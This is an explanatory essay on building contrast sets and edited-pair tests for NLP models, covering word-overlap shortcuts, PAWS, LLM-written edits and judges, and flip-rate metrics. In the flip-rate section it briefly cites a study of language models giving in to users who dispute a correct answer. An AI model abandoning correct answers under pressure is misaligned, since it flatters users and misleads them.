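Gardner and colleagues recommend that dataset makers first list the abilities the dataset should test, then sample pivots from the test set and edit them with those abilities in mind. The work varies between datasets, as three of their ten show.

In NLVR2, the model classifies a sentence about two photographs as true or false. The editors changed quantities, objects or properties in the sentence ("at least one dog" to "exactly one dog"), or replaced a photograph. For example, if the left photograph showed two dogs and the right showed one, they could make the sentence "there are more dogs on the left than on the right" false by replacing the right photograph with one that showed two dogs.

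DROP's questions about Wikipedia passages require counting, arithmetic or putting events in order. Its crowd workers had left patterns that made some questions too easy. The most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the passage. The editors added reasoning steps to questions, reversed their meaning ("shortest" to "longest") or reordered events. In one passage, the Spanish regained Bahia in the spring of 1625 and repulsed the English at Cadiz that autumn. The edited passage moves the fighting at Cadiz to the previous winter.

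The third task, dependency parsing, is to identify which word each word in a sentence depends on. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase depends on "talks". If "great urgency" replaces "local US commanders", the phrase depends on "demanded" instead. Few sentences in the test data allowed such a change. The editor had to find one, think of a natural replacement and then redo the grammatical annotation.

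Gardner and colleagues put the average time at one to three minutes per edit for most datasets, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Parsing took 10 to 15 minutes per edit. Their totals for individual datasets, which include checking, are sometimes higher. The film reviews took 70 hours for 588 edits, or about seven minutes each, while DROP took about 16 hours for 947, or one minute each.

They also advise editors not to watch a model's answers while they work, since this would steer the edits towards that model's weaknesses. Editors may try a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena deserve the effort. Someone other than the editor should then check the new labels. For PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of arguments for and against claims, two more people judged each edited pair.

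### What Gardner and colleagues found

The model tested on each dataset was at or near the best of its time. The scores are all percentages, but DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, while ROPES and MC-TACO require an exact match.

| Dataset | Task | Edits per set | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
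|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is the sentence true of the photographs? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – | – |
| IMDb | Is the film review positive? | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | – | – |
| UD English | Dependency parsing | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – | – |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is the argument for or against the claim? | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
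| DROP | Numerical questions on a passage | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
| Quoref | Questions that require working out who a pronoun refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause and effect to a new situation | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – | – |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | – | – |

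Every model did worse on the edited examples. Consistency was lower still, though it is harder to compare across datasets because a larger contrast set gives a model more chances to fail.

The parsing result shows the failure most clearly. The parser attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs. In about 76% of pairs, then, it was right on exactly one version. Because only two attachments are plausible, a parser that makes the same choice whatever follows the preposition should produce this pattern. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser relies on the words "demanded talks with" and hardly uses the rest of the phrase. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

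The original sentences were already hard, however. The parser was right on about 79% of prepositions in general, but only 64.7% of those chosen for editing. The fair baseline for the edited sentences is therefore 64.7%, because the gap between that figure and the benchmark score existed before any editing.

The edits might also have made the questions harder for anyone. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original examples from each of four datasets, along with one edit of each, leaving out whoever had written the edits. On IMDb, PERSPECTRUM and ROPES, their scores were between 0.4 and 3 points lower on the edits, a much smaller drop than the models had. On Quoref, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so greater difficulty could explain a good part of the model's drop. Some Quoref edits do look harder, such as those that insert sentences between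 a pronoun and the name it refers to. There are no human scores for DROP, MC-TACO, parsing and NLVR2, the four datasets where the models' scores fell most.

For DROP, a breakdown by type of edit partly makes up for this. In a sample of 100 edits, the model scored 67.5 on questions with added reasoning steps, 53.2 on those with reversed meaning and 47.3 on those with reordered events. The model did best on questions with added steps, even though those edits are the most likely to make a question harder. It did worst on reordered events, as we would expect if it had learned that questions follow the order of the passage.

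These models date from 2020 or earlier. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested newer ones on the DROP contrast sets. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 84.3 on the original questions, with a consistency of 53.5%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.9, with a consistency of 35.5%. The model that Gardner and colleagues tested, built specially for DROP in 2019, had a consistency of 39.0%, so o3-mini did clearly better but still failed on nearly half of the sets. The best models now available are well ahead of both newer models and would probably do better.

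### Most contrast sets do not hold pair overlap fixed

None of these drops is by itself evidence that a model counts shared words. Four of the ten datasets (NLVR2, IMDb, MATRES and the parsing data) don't involve comparing two texts, so word overlap between texts isn't defined for them. The other six do, but Gardner and colleagues did not control the overlap. They wanted edits small enough to leave accidental cues in place, and a small edit can still add or remove a shared word.

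Some of their published examples show this, with overlap again counted in whole words. One PERSPECTRUM edit changes a claim about whether uniforms should be "worn" at school to whether they should be "banned". The paired argument contains neither word, so it shares "school" and "uniforms" with the claim before and after the edit, and the overlap is unchanged. Another edit turns "Should we live in space?" into "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?" The direction of the change in overlap then depends on the measure. Against the argument that space is humanity's next frontier, the claim's coverage falls from 0.40 to 0.33, but Jaccard similarity rises from 0.11 to 0.14 because the new claim also shares the word "the" with the argument.

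A BoolQ edit creates a more serious problem because word overlap still predicts the correct answer. The passage describes the White House as the home of every US president since John Adams in 1800. The original question, "Does the president live in the White House?", has the answer yes. Five of its seven distinct words occur in the passage, a coverage of 0.71. The edited question, "Did George Washington live in the White House?", has the answer no and a coverage of 0.63, counting "Washington", which occurs in the passage as the name of the city. A rule that answers "yes" when coverage is above 0.7 and "no" otherwise gets both questions right without using the date.

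The film reviews have a similar weakness, but the shortcut is different. One edit changes "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy", so a program that only counts positive and negative words would correctly change its answer. The fairly high consistency on IMDb is therefore weak evidence that the model follows the meaning of a review.

A tester interested in the overlap shortcut can still use existing contrast sets by keeping only the pairs where the edit hardly changes the overlap. This may leave few pairs in datasets with only a few hundred edits.

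### Experts or automatic editing?

Gardner and colleagues preferred the dataset's own makers to crowd workers to write the edits, because the makers know best which abilities the data should test and would find this hard to explain to others. Crowd workers have since built at least one demanding collection, CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation. Each of its questions goes with an original passage and three edited versions. According to Gill and colleagues, people answered correctly for all four passages on 82% of the questions, while o3-mini did so on 46%. However, when Gill and colleagues showed a sample of the crowd's edits to researchers in the field, the researchers accepted 90% of those that removed a negation but only 61% of those that changed what the negation applied to.

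Gardner and colleagues also objected to automatic editing. A program can easily produce paraphrases, but to change the correct answer on purpose, it must determine the new answer. They argued that in most cases this requires a model that can already do the task.

*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that makes these edits automatically for GQA, a dataset of questions about images. Each image comes with a scene graph, a list of the objects in it with their properties and positions. For the question "Is there a fence near the puddle?", whose answer is yes, the program replaces "fence" with an object that isn't in the graph, such as "wall", and changes the answer to no. It doesn't need a model that understands images. The program edited about 29,000 questions, far more than experts could manage by hand.

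Two leading models lost 13 and 17 points on questions edited using scene graphs, which are annotations of what is in each image. Crowd workers dropped from 76.6% to 72.3%, mostly because the scene graphs misdescribed the images. The edits are only as reliable as the annotations, and few datasets have annotations this detailed. For plain text, fixed sentence templates like those of HANS can produce the edited examples instead.

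Language models have also weakened the objection, since many can now do the tasks well enough to write usable edits. But Gill and colleagues found that such edits can be valid but too easy. On pairs made of a DROP question and a version with an added reasoning step, o3-mini's consistency was 60% when people wrote the questions and 76% when GPT-4 Turbo did.

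## Making edits that change the label but keep the words

To expose the overlap shortcut, an edit must change the gold label, keep pair overlap in the same band, read naturally, and contain no word from which a model could guess the new label. Testers make such edits in three main ways, and each risks breaking different conditions. Reordering the words keeps the overlap fixed but often produces sentences that sound odd or keep the same meaning. Using a fixed rule to replace a decisive word gives more control over the label but can change the overlap. A language model can write fluent edits of any kind, but it may change too much or too little, and somebody still has to check the label.

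### Reordering the words

The PAWS dataset shows how to reorder words on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues took sentences from Quora questions and Wikipedia and put them through five steps:

1. A program tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. The sequence of tags becomes a template. In "Flights from New York to Florida", the template has two slots for places.
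2. The program refills the template with the same words. A slot accepts only words with the right tag, and each word is available once, so the new sentence has exactly the old words. To find a fluent order, the program uses beam search. It fills the slots from left to right, and at each step it keeps only the 100 unfinished sentences that a language model rates as most probable.
3. The best new sentence $s'$ passes if the language model finds it nearly as probable as the original $s$:

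$$\log P(s') \geq \log P(s) - 3.0.$$

4. People read each new sentence without seeing the original, and accept, correct or reject it.
5. Five raters decide whether the two sentences are paraphrases.

If the logarithms are natural, the threshold in step 3 lets through sentences up to about 20 times less probable than the original. Even so, only about 3% of the source sentences got past this step. The rest had no valid reordering, or their best one scored too low. Hand-written rules also removed nearly all cases where the program had only turned "A and B" into "B and A". People then checked what was left:

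| | Quora | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences sent to people | 16,280 | 50,000 |
| Accepted unchanged | 10,699 | 39,903 |
| Accepted after correction | 3,626 | 7,387 |
| Rejected | 1,955 | 2,710 |
| Accepted pairs judged non-paraphrases | 67% | 88% |
| Raters' agreement with the majority | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Pairs on which at least four raters agreed | 12,665 | 43,647 |

A third of the Quora swaps and an eighth of the Wikipedia swaps did not change the label. In one borderline pair, the first question is why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second question swaps the centuries. If one century's music differs from the other's, the reverse is also true, so the swap arguably changes nothing, but three of the five raters thought it did. Zhang and colleagues excluded such pairs from their experiments and kept only those where at least four raters chose the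 same label.

Swapping gives too few paraphrases for a balanced dataset, so Zhang and colleagues made more by back-translation. They translated the Wikipedia sentences into German and back, taking the five best translations each way, and kept results whose word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's. They also favoured results that changed the word order. Raters judged 95% of the resulting 26,897 pairs to be paraphrases. The translation models did badly on Quora questions, so the Quora part of PAWS contains only swapped pairs.

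### Regrouping PAWS into edited pairs

PAWS is a list of single items, each with two sentences and a label, so a tester who wants edited pairs has to find items that differ by one edit. The obvious choice is two items that share a source sentence, one pairing it with its back-translation (a paraphrase) and the other with its swapped version (usually not a paraphrase). The two items differ slightly in word overlap, because the swap has all the words of the source and the back-translation usually has only most of them. A model could get both right by answering "non-paraphrase" whenever the words are exactly the same, which is the reverse of the usual shortcut.

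When people corrected PAWS sentences whose words had been swapped, they sometimes restored the original, which left some items with two identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues kept these items, about 8% of the training data, because a model trained without them would rate identical sentences as dissimilar.

A better grouping holds the back-translation fixed and compares it with the source and then with the swap. Source and swap have the same words, so every overlap measure from the first section stays the same. PAWS already contains many of these items because Zhang and colleagues recombined their pairs. If the source matches its back-translation but not its swap, they labelled the swap and the back-translation as a non-paraphrase. They did the same with back-translations of the swap. Here is a made-up example of all four combinations:

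| First sentence | Second sentence | Paraphrase? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The morning train from Leeds to York was late again | The morning train to York from Leeds was delayed again | yes | 0.90 |
| The morning train from York to Leeds was late again | The morning train to York from Leeds was delayed again | no | 0.90 |
| The morning train from York to Leeds was late again | The morning train to Leeds from York was delayed again | yes | 0.90 |
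| The morning train from Leeds to York was late again | The morning train to Leeds from York was delayed again | no | 0.90 |

The first two rows form one edited pair and the last two form another. Counting the words that would have to change doesn't help a model either, because in both edited pairs the non-paraphrases need fewer changes than the paraphrases do.

To find such groups, a tester can search PAWS for items that share a sentence, checking both positions because Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order. About 13,000 of the swapped Wikipedia pairs also have a back-translation. The tester should recompute the overlap, since human corrections may have added or removed a word. The tester should also spot-check the labels on recombined items, because Zhang and colleagues derived them from two other labels, and an error in either one carries over.

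### Replacing a decisive word by rule

Many label changes can be made without reordering words. A rule can replace a word with its opposite, a number with another number, or "must" with "may", as Baral did for French legal texts in LexFlip. Each rule is supposed to change the meaning in a known way, so the editor can assign the new label when making the edit.

The difficulty is keeping the overlap between the two texts the same. Replacing a word that occurs in both texts lowers the overlap, as it did when "judge" became "lawyer" in the first section. It is safer to replace a word that the other text lacks with another word that it lacks. For example, "The dog is inside the house" entails "The dog is indoors". Changing "inside" to "outside" makes the hypothesis false, but its coverage stays at 0.75 because neither word occurs in it.

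A rule can also produce a sentence that is still true. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of "a man and a child sitting on a sofa". Replacing "child" with "girl" is meant to make the caption false, but the child may be a girl.

More elaborate rules edit a sentence's meaning instead of its words. The program in *ALEE* (2026) edits a graph that represents what a sentence means, then generates a new sentence from the graph. The generator sometimes fails to express the change, so an NLI model checks whether the old and new sentences entail each other. If they do, the program discards the edit and tries another.

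This check takes little effort, but it's poorly suited to testing for the overlap shortcut. An NLI model that relies on shared words will tend to predict that two sentences with the same words entail each other. It would then reject good edits, specifically those that best preserve the overlap. ALEE uses a model with extra training for robustness, which should reduce this problem, though a tester would want to try the checker on some known swaps first.

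### Asking a language model for the edit

A language model can be told which label the new text should have and asked to change as little as possible. Researchers usually judge the results by three measures, which Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, define as follows. Validity is the share of edits that change the prediction of some classifier $M$:

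$$\text{validity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[M(x_i) \neq M(\tilde{x}_i)],$$

where $x_i$ is an original text and $\tilde{x}_i$ its edited version. For edit size they use similarity, the cosine between numerical representations of the two texts that another model computes. A higher similarity is supposed to mean a smaller edit. For fluency they use perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the language model GPT-2 finds the $n$ tokens of the edited text:

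$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\right).$$

Lower perplexity suggests more natural text.

Their own method, iFlip, works in a loop. A language model proposes an edit, and the classifier labels it. If the label hasn't changed, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique, and tries again. The loop ends at the first success. They compared iFlip with three other methods. FIZLE, from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, asks for the edit directly, CGG points out the words that matter most to the classifier, and Causal What-Ifs has the language model revise its own attempts. These are the results with Qwen3 32B as the editor and BERT as the classifier, for news articles and for SNLI hypotheses:

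| Method | News, validity | News, similarity | News, perplexity | SNLI, validity | SNLI, similarity | SNLI, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 16.4% | 0.86 | 61 | 52.4% | 0.92 | 36 |
| CGG | 36.4% | 0.70 | 97 | 28.3% | 0.94 | 48 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 43.6% | 0.57 | 54 | 51.8% | 0.92 | 34 |
| iFlip, written critique | 73.2% | 0.54 | 50 | 75.4% | 0.91 | 47 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 97.5% | 0.47 | 66 | 60.7% | 0.93 | 43 |

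On news articles, every gain in validity comes with a loss of similarity to the original, and the most valid edits are almost new articles. On SNLI, similarity hardly varies, perhaps because any edit leaves most of a short hypothesis unchanged. Fluency isn't closely related to either validity or similarity.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a sharper trade-off between changing a prediction and keeping the edit small. They asked seven language models to make predictions from a few facts, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns over $50,000, and then to change the facts so that their own prediction would change. With so few facts, Mayne and colleagues could try every combination and find the smallest edit that worked. On the income task, 97% of the edits changed the prediction when the models could edit freely,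 but only 36% did when the models had to make the smallest possible edit. The free edits were larger than necessary. Asked to make a house expensive, OpenAI's o3 gave it the maximum size and number of rooms and floors in 46% of cases. Edit size is harder to measure in text than in tables, but a tester who asks a model for minimal edits should expect many of them to leave the label unchanged.

Validity, like MiCE's flip rate, counts changes in a model's prediction rather than in the gold label, so it's a poor guide for choosing edited pairs. If a tester kept only the edits that changed the tested model's prediction, the model would change its answer on every pair by construction. Similarity isn't ideal either, because a good representation of meaning should separate "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge paid the actor", even though the edit is small.

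None of the three measures concerns pair overlap, and a language model will often change it unless constrained. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, had GPT-5 mini edit SNLI premises while the hypotheses stayed fixed. One hypothesis was "A tall human standing", and the model made it true by adding "tall" to a premise about a man standing in front of a class. This edit raises coverage from 0.50 to 0.75, so a rule that counts shared words could get both versions right. A program can easily catch this problem by computing the overlap before and after each edit and rejecting edits that move it outside the band. This check matters most near complete coverage, where BERT's errors change abruptly.

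### Checking that the label has changed

A program can't check in the same way whether the gold label has changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had no people to check the labels, so they used only label-preserving edits. Many researchers now use a second language model as the judge, but the result depends a good deal on which model they choose.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five language models edit news articles, film reviews and SNLI pairs, and asked 15 judge models to label the results. An edit counted as successful if its new label differed from the original gold label. Ninety people also labelled samples of 45 edits. The table gives success rates for FIZLE edits by Llama 3 70B, calculated from the published differences between people and judges. (The paper describes these as judge minus human. They must be human minus judge, because otherwise some judges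 would exceed 100%.)

| Judge | News | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, the editor itself | 63% | 86% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 83% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 64% | 85% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 53% | 74% | 70% |
| RoBERTa, trained on each dataset | 43% | 79% | 63% |

On film reviews every judge was far more lenient than the people, and on SNLI every judge was stricter. The judges that most often came closest to the human results were from a different model family than the editor and had not been trained on the dataset. Judges trained on the dataset tended to do poorly, although they were the most accurate on its ordinary examples. Even the best judges were off by 23 percentage points on average.

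The human figures are hard to trust, though. People judged that the label had changed in 100% of the SNLI samples, for all five editors and both editing methods. This seems implausible for machine-made edits, since people often disagree even about ordinary SNLI pairs. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the participants. Some edits also have no clear label. For example, one edit meant to turn a baseball report into business news produced the claim that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals".

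The measure also counts a judge's mistake as a success when the judge mislabels an unchanged text. Llama 3 8B is only about 51% accurate on ordinary SNLI pairs, so roughly half of them would count as successes even if nobody had edited them. The judge should therefore label both versions, and a pair should count only if the judge gets the original right.

Judges also make the opposite error and reject edits that did change the label. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) had two language models judge 210 restaurant reviews that people had edited to change the opinion of the food but not of the service. Human labels already indicated that the edits had worked, but the two judges together accepted only 41%. They also had to reject edits for poor fluency or other changes of meaning, so not every rejection was a mistake about the label. In a pilot for another experiment, the judges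 missed real changes when edits added or removed negations or first-person words, and Klein checked those edits with a word list instead.

The errors aren't random either. Tang and Qu (2026) found this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using grammar tests in which each item has two similar sentences, one of which is supposed to be more acceptable. They compared language models with single people and small panels on 348 English items, each with about 20 human judgments. Models choosing between the two sentences agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of items, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But on 19 items, at most half the people supported the official label. The models caught only 9–20% of these, while one person caught 47%. Most labels are right, so a checker that nearly always accepts them looks accurate.

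Tang and Qu then tested ten smaller language models on English and Quebec French items. Among items whose labels people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged as doubtful than on those it accepted. They also scored lower on items that a single person flagged, but only by 13.7 points. Dropping everything that Gemini flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than dropping items at random. If the same holds for edited pairs, which seems likely, filtering with a language model will remove some of the edits on which models fail.

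Skipping the check is worse. Suppose that 10% of the edits in a test don't change the label, though the answer key says they do. A perfect model correctly gives the same answer to both versions of these pairs, and the key marks it wrong each time. Its correct flip rate, the share of edited pairs on which it gets both versions right, comes out at 90%. More generally, let $e$ be the share of failed edits, $c$ the model's correct flip rate on the good pairs, and $r$ the share of failed edits on which its answers match the wrong key. Then

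$$\text{measured rate} = (1-e)\,c + e\,r.$$

The perfect model has $c = 1$ and $r = 0$. A model with $c = 0.8$ and $r = 0$ scores 72%, which is 18 points below the perfect model instead of 20. A more serious problem is that a model can beat the perfect model by getting every original right and changing its answer after any edit. Such a model has $c = 1$ and $r = 1$, and it scores 100%.

PAWS shows roughly how large $e$ can be when human raters don't check the edits. If Zhang and colleagues had assumed that every swap changes the meaning, a perfect model would have scored about 67% on the Quora swaps and 88% on the Wikipedia ones. They built a set of 656,000 pairs on that assumption, but used it only for a first round of training. A tester who can't check every edit can have people label a random sample. If 20 of 200 edits failed, the true share is probably between 6% and 14%, and the tester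 can't distinguish scores around 90% from perfect ones.

### Telltale edits

An edit can meet the other conditions and still reveal its label. Hsieh and colleagues found this problem in tests for models that match images with text. In each item, the model must choose between a true caption for an image and a false one that differs slightly. The false captions were made by rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words, and some, such as "The grass is eating the horse", were implausible enough to reject without the image.

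Hsieh and colleagues tried two programs that were not given the images. One rated how plausible a caption was and the other rated its grammar. On nine of ten existing test tasks, these programs did better than the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used type of model for matching images and text.

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove these clues. ChatGPT wrote the false captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical, and people removed those that happened to be true. The researchers then balanced the data. For each item, they calculated how much higher the true caption scored than the false one on plausibility and on grammar. They grouped items by these two margins, matched each group with the one in which the false caption led by the same margins, and discarded items from the larger group until the two were equal in size. The two programs then scored 49–50%,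 no better than guessing. SugarCrepe also excludes false captions made by adding "no" or "not", because the negation itself would show which caption was false.

The repair did not stop models from choosing the correct caption without the image. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write captions, then gave it only the captions from SugarCrepe. It chose correctly on 82.4% of the test, compared with 72.9% for a CLIP model that saw the images. This is partly because some false captions add an object or a property, which makes them longer. On these, picking the caption with the higher total probability under Llama 2 13B was right over 90% of the time. Balancing the test against one grammar program did not even protect it from closely related programs. On captions with an added object, the original program scored 46%, while two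 related programs scored 89% and 97%.

Filtering can therefore remove only the clues that the filter detects. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source and asking models to match several captions with several images at once.

Text matching has the same problem, and language models can make it worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. They then trained BERT to guess the label from the hypothesis alone, and it was right on 72% of the human-written hypotheses and 86–96% of the model-written ones. GPT-4 often contradicted a premise by saying that people were swimming. The word "swimming" occurs in over 16,000 of its hypotheses, and 92% of those are contradictions. The models wrote new hypotheses rather than making small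 edits, but an editor with similar habits would also introduce words that predict the label.

The same experiment can check any set of edits. A tester trains a classifier on only the text that was edited, and if the classifier beats guessing on held-out items, that text contains clues to the label. Failing to beat guessing is weaker evidence that there are no clues, since SugarCrepe passed such a check with two programs and failed with others.

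It's safer to design the test so that each text appears equally often with each label. Román Jaimes did this for hypotheses. Each one occurs with two premises and two different labels, so phrases such as "nobody is", which always meant contradiction in SNLI's training data, now have each label half the time. A model that reads only the hypothesis gives the same answer both times, so it can't get both right. The edited premises could still contain clues to the label. The four-way grouping of PAWS prevents this too, because each of the four sentences occurs once in a paraphrase pair and once in a non-paraphrase pair. A swapped sentence may sound slightly odd, but a model can't use the oddness to predict the label.

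## Flip rate, correct flip rate and consistency

Once the edited pairs are ready, the tester runs the model on both members of each pair and compares the answers. Take a matching task with two labels, "match" and "non-match", in which every original is a match and every edit is a non-match. There are four possible outcomes:

| Answer on the original | Answer on the edit | Which answers are right | Does the answer change? |
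|---|---|---|---|
| match | non-match | both | yes |
| match | match | only the original | no |
| non-match | non-match | only the edit | no |
| non-match | match | neither (a reversed flip) | yes |

Tests of programs that look for security flaws in code use the same four outcomes, and each pair is a flawed function and its repaired version. *Let the Trial Begin* (2025) lists the outcomes as correct, vulnerable, benign and reversed predictions.

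The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the answer changes, so it includes pairs where both answers are right and pairs where both are wrong. The correct flip rate counts only the pairs where both are right, and it equals consistency when each contrast set has two members. The flip rate minus the correct flip rate is the share of reversed flips, where both answers are wrong.

A model that makes a reversed flip has reacted to the edit, so it isn't relying on the shared words alone, but it has the relation backwards. The edit-distance rule in the first section did this when the actor and the judge traded places. Reversed flips count toward the flip rate, so they can make a model look better than it is. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for models that judge memes. In one case, extra training raised the flip rate by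 12.4 points but the correct flip rate by only 4.3, so reversed flips made up about two thirds of the increase.

### Other meanings of "flip rate"

In bias tests, a high flip rate is bad. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) discuss audits of medical AI that change only a detail about the patient, such as race, sex or type of insurance. The right treatment stays the same, so a flip counts against the model. They abbreviate their measure, the "counterfactual flip rate", as CFR, which Saha and colleagues also use for the correct flip rate. A CFR of 5% would be reassuring in a bias test but very poor in an edited-pair test.

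In work on generated edits, the flip rate measures how well the editing program performs, as it did for MiCE. *iFlip* uses "label flipping rate" for what the previous section called validity, and Wang and colleagues use "label flip rate" for the success rates in their comparison of judges.

Flip rates are also used when the question stays the same. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measures how often a model changes its answer after a user disputes it, and notes that a single flip rate does not distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pressure. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compares a model with a compressed copy of itself. The two can have nearly the same accuracy even when many individual answers differ, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out.

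To interpret a published flip rate, a reader therefore needs to know what changed between the two runs and whether the correct answer also changed.

### How the rates depend on accuracy

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the originals, $b$ its accuracy on the edits and $c$ its correct flip rate. The model is right on the original either because it got both members right or because it got only the original right, so the share of pairs with only the original right is $a - c$. In the same way, the share with only the edit right is $b - c$. The remaining pairs are those with both answers wrong:

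$$1 - c - (a - c) - (b - c) = 1 - a - b + c.$$

Adding the pairs with both right gives

$$\text{flip rate} = 2c + 1 - a - b.$$

None of the four shares can be negative, which limits the correct flip rate to

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \le c \le \min(a, b).$$

Putting these limits into the formula for the flip rate shows that it must lie between $|a+b-1|$ and $1-|a-b|$.

Suppose a model gets 80% of the originals and 30% of the edits right. Its correct flip rate can be anything from 10% to 30%, and its flip rate anything from 10% to 50%:

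| | Lowest possible | Middle | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Only the original right | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Only the edit right | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Flip rate | 10% | 30% | 50% |

A model at the low end gives the same answer to both versions in nine pairs out of ten, much as an overlap rule would. A model at the high end changes its answer on half the pairs, but two in five of those flips are reversed. Accuracy computed separately on each version doesn't distinguish these models, so the tester has to record which answers come from the same pair.

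A model's accuracies on the originals and on the edits sometimes limit its flip rate so narrowly that pairing the examples adds almost no information. If a model gets every original right, its flip rate and its correct flip rate both equal its accuracy on the edits. BERT came close to this on much of HANS. On relative clauses, it got 99% of the entailments and 18% of the non-entailments right, so its flip rate would be between 17% and 19% however those examples were paired. On conjunctions, where the accuracies were 77% and 39%, the flip rate could be anywhere from 16% to 62%.

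The table has another consequence. With the two accuracies fixed, each additional correct flip brings an additional reversed flip, because

$$\text{both right} - \text{both wrong} = a + b - 1.$$

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, call this difference the net score, and *AEGIS* (2026) uses it under another name to penalise reversed predictions. Both present it as a measure for pairs, but if every item gets an answer, it depends only on the two accuracies. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 71.0% of the flawed functions in Cichoń and Dmitruk's main test and cleared 44.8% of the repaired ones. Its net score was 15.8%, which is the sum of those two figures minus 100%. The net score is useful because it is zero for any model that ignores the edit, but it can't replace the correct flip rate.

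Many tests include edits from match to non-match and from non-match to match. The formulas still hold, but comparing accuracy on originals with accuracy on edits can hide a bias toward one label. If half the edits go each way, a model that always answers "match" gets 50% of the originals and 50% of the edits right, which looks like balanced guessing. Grouping the items by gold label reveals the bias, because the model gets 100% of the match items and 0% of the non-match items right.

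### What crude strategies score

A rule that uses only word overlap has a flip rate of 0% because the edit doesn't change the overlap. This is true even if the rule labels some pairs "match" and others "non-match".

A model that guesses "match" with probability $p$, whatever the input, makes a correct flip with probability $p(1-p)$ and a reversed flip with the same probability. Its flip rate is therefore $2p(1-p)$. Both rates are highest for a fair coin, which flips on 50% of pairs and gets both members right on 25%. Here is how some simple strategies compare when every original is a match:

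| Strategy | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, edits | Flip rate | Correct flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "match" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Match" at random, 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Solves 60% of pairs, answers "match" on the rest | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always reversed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

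The first three strategies all have an overall accuracy of 50%. F1, another common score, is even highest for the worst of them. It combines precision (the share of declared matches that are real) with recall (the share of real matches that the model finds). For a guesser, F1 is $2p/(1+2p)$, which is 0.50 for the coin and 0.67 for always answering "match".

Random guessing gives a correct flip rate of 25%, but that is a misleading pass mark because a model that strongly prefers one answer rarely flips at all, so it can respond to some of the edits and still score lower. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's code test, 65 of 68 models scored below 25%, yet 30 of the 68 made clearly more correct flips than reversed ones. Comparing a model's correct flips with its reversed flips is fairer, since guessing produces equal numbers of each on average.

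Real models also tend to flip less often than a guesser with the same overall preference. They find some texts more match-like than others, so the chance of answering "match" differs from pair to pair. If the average chance is $\bar p$, the expected flip rate for a model that ignores the edit is

$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) - 2\,\text{Var}(p).$$

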